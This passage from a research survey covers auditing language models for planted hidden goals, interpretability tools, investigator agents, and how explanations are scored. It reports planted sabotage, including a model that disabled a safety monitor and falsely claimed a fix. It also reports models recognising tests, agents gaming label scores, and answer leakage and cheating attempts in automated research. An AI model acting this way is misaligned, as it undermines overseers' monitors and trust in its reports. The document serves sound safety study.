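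The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but a later test by Marks and colleagues weakened the case this makes for white-box tools. They searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1 had used, and an invented document ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may simply have responded to the topic of misbehaving AI, without exposing anything the model was hiding. The autoencoder did better than this search on other inputs. Given a transcript in which the model slipped chocolate into a recipe, it activated features for reward-model errors, while a search for similar texts usually failed. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help an audit in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether it does in practice.

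### An agent plays the same game

More blind tests with people are hard to arrange because skilled auditors are scarce and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer. An AI agent can start afresh as often as the experimenters like. In July 2025 Anthropic had an investigator agent play the game, letting it chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won in 13 per cent of single runs.

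Anthropic singles out the agent's tendency to fixate on its early ideas as a weakness. For example, an agent that sees a film recommendation in its second conversation might guess that the model's purpose is to advertise. It would then ask about films and products, get more recommendations and count them as confirmation. Extra time doesn't help much, because each new question comes from the first guess. A fresh run may open with a question about cooking and base its first guess on the chocolate instead. Anthropic therefore ran many agents in parallel and had an outer process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

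A simple calculation gives a sense of how well the pooling worked. If runs succeeded independently of one another, and the outer process always recognised a right answer, the chance of winning with *n* runs would be

1 − 0.87ⁿ

That comes to 43 per cent for four runs and 75 per cent for ten. If Anthropic pooled more than about four runs, either the agents tended to miss the same things or combining the findings lost some right answers.

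The agent's 42 per cent is not directly comparable with the human teams' three successes out of four. Four attempts are too few to give a human success rate, and all three teams with access like the agent's succeeded. The people also saw the game once, without preparation, whereas Anthropic used the same game both to develop and to test the agent. The company took precautions against tailoring the agent to this one puzzle, but warns that the results may still be unrepresentative. A run by one agent is also hard to compare with the work of a team that spent 31 researcher-hours. The agents also failed in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so Anthropic is cautious about using them to predict which tools would help human auditors.

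Anthropic tested two more agents at the same time. An evaluation agent writes and runs tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to see what goes wrong, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. But it produces many possibly worrying transcripts, and a person has to go through them to see which ones matter.

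In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues had a stronger agent play the hidden-goal game in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it lacked knowledge of the published game. Their new tool decodes activations without being given a question. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activation.

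Agents with this decoder found the hidden goal without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read the decoder's descriptions of the activations, some of which identified the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. The decoder had one advantage, which was that it started as a copy of the audited model and so had already been shaped by the invented documents. An auditor inside a company could make such a copy, but an outsider in Team 4's position could not.

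These agents did better when they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, than when they could also search the data from later stages. With access to all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they assumed that bad behaviour starts there. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The new win rates can't be compared with those from 2025 because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different agent and changed the grading. The earlier grader had given too little credit to reports with proof from the model's internals.

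### Fifty-six models instead of one

The hidden-goal game tests auditors on one model with one secret. *AuditBench* covers 14 planted behaviours, including constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and faked solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which worked better. The combinations give 56 models.

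The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In each run it questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model checked whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools, which comes to 896 audits per set. No pool of human auditors could do that many. Allowing ten guesses is generous, though, because a developer would still have to find out which of the ten, if any, was correct.

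| The agent's tools | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5 |
| Chat and plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Chat and model-written user messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Chat and replies begun for the model, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Chat and any one of these three techniques, without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9 |
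| Chat and activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3 |

Chat was enough for behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery. The best tool has the target continue a piece of ordinary text instead of responding as a chat assistant. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may still include it in a made-up news story. The helper model writes many different openings, runs them all and gives the agent the results in one batch. Without the helper, the same technique did no better than chat.

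White-box tools gave mixed results. On models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the behaviour had been planted with documents, but made almost no difference when it had been planted with demonstrations. On models with the stronger training, the agent did three or four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone, for both documents and demonstrations.

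Some large effects don't show up in the averages. One group of models expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific laws on AI. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. The autoencoder had listed features about AI governance and regulation, so the agent asked about AI policy and noticed the bias. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model with each of two black-box tools.

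The hardest models to audit were those trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and most did worse than chat. Nobody knows whether a future model with a real hidden goal would be more like these or the easier ones, so a tool's average across all 56 models is a poor guide to its performance in a real audit.

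### Good evidence that an agent does not use

The researchers also tested the tools without an agent, by running each tool on each model and asking a language model to judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did little to help the investigator agent. *AuditBench* calls this difference the tool-to-agent gap and traces it to three causes.

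In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain-text continuation without the helper model, it never used the tool. It also used some tools badly. When it could write the opening of a reply, it often chose words that the audited model would probably have said anyway, so the continuation revealed nothing new. The helper model partly solves these problems by doing the work for the agent.

Misleading tool output can also misdirect an agent. The instructions supplied with Petri, Anthropic's automated tester, mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes misconduct. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and about half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They missed several behaviours that chat alone would have revealed. Shifting the activations towards honesty did more harm, because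 the altered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

The last cause is that the agent can fail to form the right hypothesis from the evidence. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder's output included a strong hint, a feature about input and output formats in programming competitions. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was writing the expected answers into its code. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

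A person or a larger model might do better at this last step, but *AuditBench* had no human auditors for comparison. Some evidence suggests that people also have trouble with these tools. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues reported strong results on four auditing tasks, all with planted behaviours or secrets. In a later report, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers in the MATS training programme tried the method on a range of safety questions. They saw some signal on tasks close to the oracles' training tasks, but otherwise got little use out of the oracles and found it very hard to judge how well they worked.

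### Behaviours that nobody planted

An auditor of a real model often starts with something odd that the model did and wants to know why. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026) tested whether white-box tools help an agent answer that question. Nobody had planted the behaviours, so the researchers had to find the correct explanations by experiment. An investigator agent picked out surprising responses to real users' prompts, then changed one thing in the prompt at a time and reran the model to see whether the behaviour went away.

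For example, the open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake occurred in one response out of 30. The model had evidently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

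The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others were also allowed up to five calls to an Activation Oracle, to the decoder from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, or to a sparse autoencoder.

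None of the three tools improved the predictions, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predicting agent. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still did not improve. The tools' outputs did change the agents' answers, sometimes for the better, but about as often the tool misled the agent or missed what mattered.

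The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would alter and the behaviour itself, but they lacked the connection between the two. The decoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. An agent could learn that the model was representing parameter names and a range of numbers, but it could already see both in the conversation.

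This helps to explain why the same tools do better with planted behaviours. If activations refer to reward models while the model is writing a recipe, an agent can find the oddity by looking for ideas that appear nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other possible causes. So the success of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents is compatible with the failure of these ones. Decoders may well help with a secret unrelated to the topic at hand, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. But the evidence comes from secrets that experimenters planted by narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces.

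Supporters of decoders often say they are best for suggesting ideas that an auditor can then check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The decoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the decoder, re-examined four of its published cases and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for the decoder, although a cause that is easy to guess afterwards may not have been the first one an auditor would check.

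The prediction test also has limits. The agents could only read the activations, because an agent that could change the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment and look up the answer. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. In practice, an auditor who can run the experiment should do so. A full investigation by the first agent cost one or two dollars. The tools matter most for questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Failure on the easier questions suggests the tools may also fail on these harder ones.

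### One person and one agent

In the audits described so far, people and agents worked separately. They work together when Anthropic checks a new model before release, and Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that arrangement in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of Anthropic, and trained three copies to sabotage the company's work. Two learned from examples of subtle sabotage and one from examples of blatant damage. None was trained to evade an audit. The five models in the test also included the starting version and another harmless copy.

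Petri then used the settings of a real audit to produce about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor was supposed to look for and reported that it had fixed the problem. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

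Bowman classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, so the score alone is modest evidence. The transcripts are stronger evidence, because Bowman found several clear acts of sabotage by each saboteur.

Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The automatic summaries of individual transcripts almost always noted the evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the program combined the results from thousands of transcripts. Suppose 2,100 transcripts have an average misconduct score of 3, and ten of them are outright sabotage that should score 10. Those ten raise the average by only about 0.03. The saboteurs' averages also did not stand out because the harmless models, too, behaved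 more erratically than a normal Claude model.

Bowman had two hours for 2,100 transcripts, less than four seconds each, so he read only those with the highest scores, including scores for merely bizarre behaviour. He also had to decide how much weight to give a single bad transcript, in which one of the harmless models, acting as a monitor, had filed a clearly false report. He looked for similar cases, found no clear ones, and kept his estimate below 50 per cent.

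Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audits still need a human in the loop. The experiment supports this for the audit as they ran it in January 2026, but it is weaker evidence that the reader has to be human. The program had already flagged the right transcripts, and a second agent told to read the worst ones and ignore the averages might have reached the same verdict, though the researchers did not try this. They do say that the automatic scores would have been enough if the harmless models had behaved as well as the Claude models that Anthropic releases, so Bowman's reading mattered mainly because the comparison was hard.

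The saboteurs were also easy to detect in some respects. They sometimes stated their intentions in their written reasoning, and they damaged some coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would show the sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do well.

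A model might also behave better during an audit because it recognises that it is being tested. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a new version of Petri with more realistic scenarios, meant to make this less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their decoder to look for signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 standard tests. On ten of the tests, the decoder's descriptions suggested recognition in more than 5 per cent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in anything it wrote, so a person reading only the transcripts would see no sign of it.

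## Judging explanations with people and with automatic scores

Researchers who explain an ordinary neuron or attention head usually lack the known answer that a planted behaviour would give them to check against. They can ask people to judge the explanation or have a program score it. The program is far cheaper, and it may be the only practical choice for thousands of explanations. But a score measures something narrower than whether an explanation is right, and optimizing a system for a higher score may not improve its explanations.

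### Experts, lay people and formulas

Researchers long relied on their own sense of what looked understandable, an attitude Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sum up as "you'll know it when you see it". Their paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposes three kinds of evaluation instead.

In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in their real work. To test explanations of a diagnostic system, for example, researchers have doctors diagnose patients with the system's help and count the errors the doctors catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well doctors do when another person explains the case. This kind of study directly tests whether the explanations serve their purpose. But it takes a lot of specialists' time, and researchers must design it carefully to rule out other reasons for better diagnoses. A good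 result for one disease also may not hold for another.

In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task. Suppose a bank's model decides who gets a loan. A volunteer reads an explanation of the model and a new applicant's details, then predicts the decision. Or she sees a refusal and says what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. The right answer is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong about the applicant. Volunteers are cheaper and easier to find than loan officers, so the study can be larger. But an explanation that helps volunteers predict the model's decisions may not help a loan officer notice a bad decision.

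A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable property, such as the number of rules in a decision tree, and counts the tree with fewer rules as more interpretable. A program can repeat this thousands of times at almost no cost. But it is hard to know whether the property has anything to do with human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore consider such measures most suitable when earlier experiments with people have validated them. They also accept these measures for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

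The correlation score for neuron labels is a measure of this last kind. OpenAI found that people prefer the higher-scoring labels, which partly validates the score but doesn't show that those labels help anyone predict what the model will do.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For instance, a clinical system might be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. If doctors could list all their requirements, a program could check the system against the list. The same problem affects automatic scores for explanations, because somebody has to write down in advance what a good explanation does.

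### An agent marked against published explanations

Human researchers have published explanations of some circuits, and these can serve as an answer key. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, uses six analyses this way. In each, researchers had sorted a circuit's components into groups by function. Two analyses covered the "Mary and John" sentences, in different models. In the other four, a model had to give a plausible end year for a war, complete an acronym, name the colour of an object, or say which object was in a certain box. The circuits had 8 to 64 components, in two to seven groups.

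The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 example prompts and studied one component at a time. It could see which words an attention head attends to, convert a component's output into the words it makes more likely, and replace an activation with one from another prompt. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and designed new experiments to decide between them. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups and described what each group does, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the published ones.

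The main score for the groups was

accuracy = (1/*m*) Σⱼ [ (1/|*K*ⱼ|) Σ_{c∈Kⱼ} 1(*ŷ*(*c*) = *y*(*c*)) ]

Here *m* is the number of groups the agent made, *K*ⱼ is one of them, *y*(*c*) is the published group of component *c*, and *ŷ*(*c*) is the published group that GPT-5 chose. The last term is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose the agent makes a group of four heads, three of which belong to the published group that GPT-5 chose, and a second group with one head, which is correct. The accuracy is (3/4 + 1)/2, or 87.5 per cent, although only four of the five heads (80 per cent) are right, because small groups count as much as large ones.

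For comparison, the researchers had Claude write its descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of results, where it could not run experiments. The agent did about as well as this baseline. Both came reasonably close to the published explanations but usually did not match them fully.

The score compares only final answers, so it can miss the value of the agent's experiments. While studying one of the heads that copy "Mary", the agent tried a sentence about a company that sends a proposal to a client. It concluded that the head works with people's names but not with companies. The published description doesn't mention this limit. If the agent is right, its explanation is better than the researchers', but GPT-5 could only score it by comparing it with theirs.

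### Doubtful answers, remembered answers and good guesses

The answer key also had errors, or at least imprecise labels. Earlier researchers had described one head in the smaller Pythia model as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or word piece just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. That is far more often than chance, so the label has some basis, but it is wrong for most of the passages. An agent that reports this accurately may get a lower score.

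The task with the boxes had a similar problem, because a single label covered heads that behaved very differently. The published analysis lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to find the object in the right box and copy it. In a test on 500 prompts, 28 of the 40 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time, and one did so in 2 per cent of cases. A head that picks the right object 30 per cent of the time is still useful, since a prompt can list seven objects.

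Memorisation was another problem, because Claude, like GPT-5, could describe the "Mary and John" circuit without running anything. But during the analysis it never said that it recognised the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its answers weren't perfect. Someone who read only its reports would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the paper.

The researchers tested how much Claude relied on memory by spoiling its evidence. They mixed each tool's real results with a shuffled copy:

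(1 − *α*) · real result + *α* · shuffled result

Accuracy fell sharply once *α* passed 0.7, so Claude was using the experiments. An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well at any *α*. Below 0.7 the noise made little difference. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or enough of the real pattern may have survived for Claude to recover it.

Claude also made good guesses. It did not recognise the task with the boxes and said so. It then reasoned that a model would have to link each object to its box, store the link, identify which box the question is about and retrieve the object. This is roughly what the published analysis found. An agent can therefore get much of the answer right by knowing what the task requires. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but a high score for it doesn't show that the agent can study a model whose method nobody would guess, such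 as the one that did modular addition with Fourier transforms.

Researchers could avoid the memory problem by using unpublished circuits, but people would first have to analyse those circuits by hand, then keep the results out of any future model's training data. Automating the explanations would therefore continue to depend on the slow human work it is meant to replace.

### Swapping parts of the model

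Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads really do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change what the model does. The test exchanges the part of each head that decides where it looks, and separately the part that decides what information it passes on. After each swap, a program measures how far the model's predictions for the next word have moved. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and averages the two results:

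distance = ½ (√JSD for where the heads look + √JSD for what they pass on)

The program then checks whether heads in one group are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. If *a* is a head's average distance to its own group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the head fits its group well, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table gives the average over all heads for five of the tasks.

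| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups beat random ones everywhere, which suggests that the test detects something real. Both automatic systems usually scored between the two. Results varied a lot from run to run, and the test could help a researcher choose the best of several runs without asking an expert. On the acronym task, for example, each system's best run scored 0.30, higher than the published groups.

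The test has a large gap, though, because it checks the grouping and ignores the descriptions. If the agent grouped the right heads together but wrongly described them as date detectors, the silhouette score would be just as high, so a person or another test still has to check the descriptions. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look alike, since swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and do not expect it to solve the other problems they found.

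### When careful labels score badly

Scores become less reliable when a system optimizes for them. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, found this while trying to improve on Delphi, a widely used program that labels the features of sparse autoencoders. They read Delphi's labels for 50 features and judged 19 inadequate. Some were too broad or too narrow, two were wrong, and one took 89 words to say what a person could say in 14. Seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature was about the word the model would produce next.

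The two researchers built an agent to label features, which could test its labels and alter a feature to see the effect. They also had human experts label features with similar tools. For 27 features, Claude Haiku 4.5 then used each label to predict which sentences would activate the feature (detection) and which words in those sentences would activate it (fuzzing).

| Label written by | Detection (per cent) | Fuzzing (per cent) |
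|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 |

One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This label scored 59 per cent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts scored lower because their labels were thorough. More than 98 per cent of a feature's activations are weaker and messier than the top examples. A label that covers them needs qualifications, which led the scoring model to make mistakes.

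The experts' labels may not be better in every respect. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the quality criteria themselves, and the experts wrote their labels to meet them. A larger model than Haiku might also have handled the qualifications. On a third measure, which doesn't use a language model's predictions, the three sets of labels scored almost the same. The features may be part of the problem, since many may not have a meaning that fits into one sentence. But Delphi's short label leaves out "to date", and a user who sees 97.5 per cent next to it has no reason to check it.

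The agent learned to work toward a higher score. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then rephrased its label 45 times without investigating further, gaining two percentage points. It rarely altered features to see their effects, because the findings didn't raise the score. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several label styles and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

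Picking the label with the highest score can mislead researchers even when no one tries to game the score. Suppose a program writes 100 labels that are all equally good, and their scores vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will on average be about 7.5 points above the mean. A researcher who sees only that label will think the search worked. Scoring the label again on new examples would reveal the error, because its score should drop back to the average.

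### Explanations that language models can read

Singh and colleagues had their coding agent aim for statistical models that a language model could read. GPT-4o had to answer questions from the printout of each statistical model, and these questions resemble Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests for volunteers. In one, the printout contains the equation *y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01, and GPT-4o has to predict *y* for given inputs.

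The coding agent saw 43 of the 200 questions while it worked. It had instructions not to write the answers into its designs, but some designs' printouts contained them anyway. Those designs did much worse on the other 157 questions, which revealed the cheating. Among designs not suspected of cheating, scores on the two sets of questions were fairly well correlated (0.65). Scores stayed similar when GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o as the reader.

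The later gains on the data-analysis benchmark seem to come from the designs themselves, because when Singh and colleagues told the agents to use either of two existing packages of interpretable models, it made little or no difference. With the new designs, agents were more likely to notice, for example, that gender had a small but real effect in a mortgage dataset.

There is some reason to think that people would find the designs readable too. The coding agent often put hard limits on their size, such as a shallow tree or only a few variables, and researchers have long used the same limits to help human readers. Ordinary linear regression, which many people can read, passed 69 per cent of the 157 questions. The new design that passed 71 per cent was hardly more readable by this measure, but its predictions were much more accurate, so it would be useful even if people found it only as easy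 to read as linear regression.

However, language models and people don't always find the same things hard. GPT-4o failed a question that asked which input would produce a certain output, although the equation contained all the information needed to answer it. A person who remembers school algebra could solve it by hand. But a language model can work through a long table of coefficients that would bore most people, who might prefer a graph that the model can't see.

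Some designs also print a simpler equation than the one they use. For example, they calculate a prediction with a bent line but print a single average slope. GPT-4o can still pass if its answers are close enough. A person relying on the same printout would have an easy-to-follow but slightly unfaithful explanation, and the error could be largest for unusual cases. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people, and suggest user studies. Volunteers could answer the same questions from the same printouts.

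### Rewarding whatever helps

An automatic score doesn't have to measure readability. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes automating interpretability research and rewarding methods that help an AI agent do other tasks. It counts any white-box method that improves on black-box ones as interpretability, whether or not a person could follow it.

The tasks are questions about a model that are expensive to answer by trial and error but cheap to check. One is to estimate how well a model could do at something with the best possible prompt. A program can find the answer by trying an enormous number of prompts, and a good interpretability method should get there with much less computing. The reward is

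*R* = Eₜ[ *R*ₜ( Eₓ[ *I*(*x*, *t*, *v*) ] ) ]

The method *I* first examines the model without knowing the tasks and produces a stored description, *v*. It then uses *v* to answer questions *x* from a task *t*. Each task has its own scoring rule, *R*ₜ, and E stands for an average, first over a task's questions and then over all the tasks. The full loop works like this:

1. A research agent develops an interpretability method with the help of some training tasks.
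2. A program applies the method to the model once and stores the description.
3. A second agent tries tasks that the research agent has never seen, without the method, and the program records its results and how much computing it used.
4. The second agent tries them again with the method and the stored description.
5. The program rewards the method for better results and for less computing, and averages the reward over the tasks.
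6. The program keeps the best method so far, adjusts the research agent and starts again.

The unseen tasks are meant to prevent the kind of cheating that Singh and colleagues found. A probe that detects one thing would get little reward, because it would be useless for most other tasks. The reward also accounts for the compute used, because an agent could solve many of the tasks by brute force without understanding anything about the model. The proposal estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough. Some of them must be used only for a final test, because a program that keeps choosing the method with the highest reward will gradually overfit to the tasks used to calculate that reward.

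Another rule is that no language model may judge the results. With enough training, a method would learn the judge's biases instead of facts about the model under study. The rule keeps those biases out of the reward, but it also excludes some of the questions that matter most for safety. For example, a search for situations in which a model behaves badly needs a way to recognise bad behaviour, which in practice usually means a person or another language model.

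According to the proposal itself, this limit may mean that the approach is usable only for safety problems with well-specified objectives. To study whether a model seeks power or would resist correction, researchers must first work out what those ideas mean, so they can't write the scoring rule in advance. Methods trained on other tasks might still help. For example, a description that is good for estimating a model's best performance might also show whether the model is failing on purpose. But there would be little reason to expect the description to include a goal that the model pursued over a much longer period than any task covered.

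Success would not necessarily help people understand the model better. The author gives a 5 per cent chance to a complete translation of the model into understandable parts, and 35 per cent to new kinds of structure that explain most of its performance and that human researchers could learn from. A collection of separate tricks that work but offer no systematic insight gets 25 per cent, methods that succeed by searching over the model's behaviour without interpreting it get 15 per cent, and everything else gets 20 per cent.

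### The forecast and the research so far

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* expects this kind of automation between 2027 and 2030, with 66 per cent confidence. The forecast assumes that AI would have to manage research projects that take a person 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of the tasks AI can manage doubles every 100 to 250 days.

The measure behind these figures comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon of two hours means that an agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert two hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the data, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 110 days, but forecasts that growth will slow in 2026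 or 2027.

If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, it must double 1.3 more times to reach 40 hours and about six more times to reach 1,000. If it doubles every 110 days, it will reach those lengths in autumn 2026 and early 2028. If it doubles every 250 days, it will reach them in spring 2027 and mid-2030. So the forecast has held up well, and agents may already be able to do the shortest of these projects. But METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

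Automated research has already produced results where a good score exists. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher left Claude running overnight to improve sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. By morning, Claude had raised the score from 0.88 to 0.95. Within another day, with occasional advice, it reached 0.97, partly by adapting a 2010 algorithm that the researcher had never heard of. A commenter suspected that many such gains are noise, because an AI system can try far more ideas than a person can. Someone replied that some of this had probably happened here too.

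The tests in Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* are less open to that objection. Claude had to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. It closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on benchmarks Claude had never seen, in Petri's simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

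On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, and the proposals of six experienced researchers averaged 20 per cent. But Claude could make more than 150 attempts and learn from each, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. A separate model monitored about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39.

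These projects automate much of the research, but people chose the behaviours and the benchmarks. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The projects also fall short of the loop in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, which has to produce methods that help with many different questions about a model. The forecast in that piece depends as much on somebody writing suitable tasks as on agents becoming more capable.

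The remaining work is mostly judgement. Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Deciding what test results imply about a model's safety is fuzzy, and they argue that people are systematically bad at it. Having a person approve the agent's conclusions therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

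More agents may not help either, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents check an explanation, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious error. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five cases if they always make the same mistakes, and their agreement will look equally reassuring either way.

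## How people perform when explanations help them oversee AI

AI agents that check one another can all miss the same error, so many safety plans leave the last check to a person and give her an explanation, on the assumption that it will make her a better overseer. Researchers have tested this assumption in controlled experiments, first on small decisions such as pricing an apartment and more recently on the work of language models and agents.

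An explanation can help people predict what a model will do or catch its mistakes, or it may only make them trust the model more. The main worry is overreliance, where people accept an AI system's wrong output when they could have noticed the error. Experimenters usually measure it as the percentage of wrong suggestions that people accept, although some of those errors may have been impossible to spot. One cause is automation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Confirmation bias* as a tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

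### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some had a model that used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, while others had one that used eight. Half of the participants could see the model's formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 to the price, and half saw only its answers. The two models gave the same prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

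In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's price. They also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. But they did not follow it any more closely, even though most people would have done better to accept the model's prices than to adjust them.

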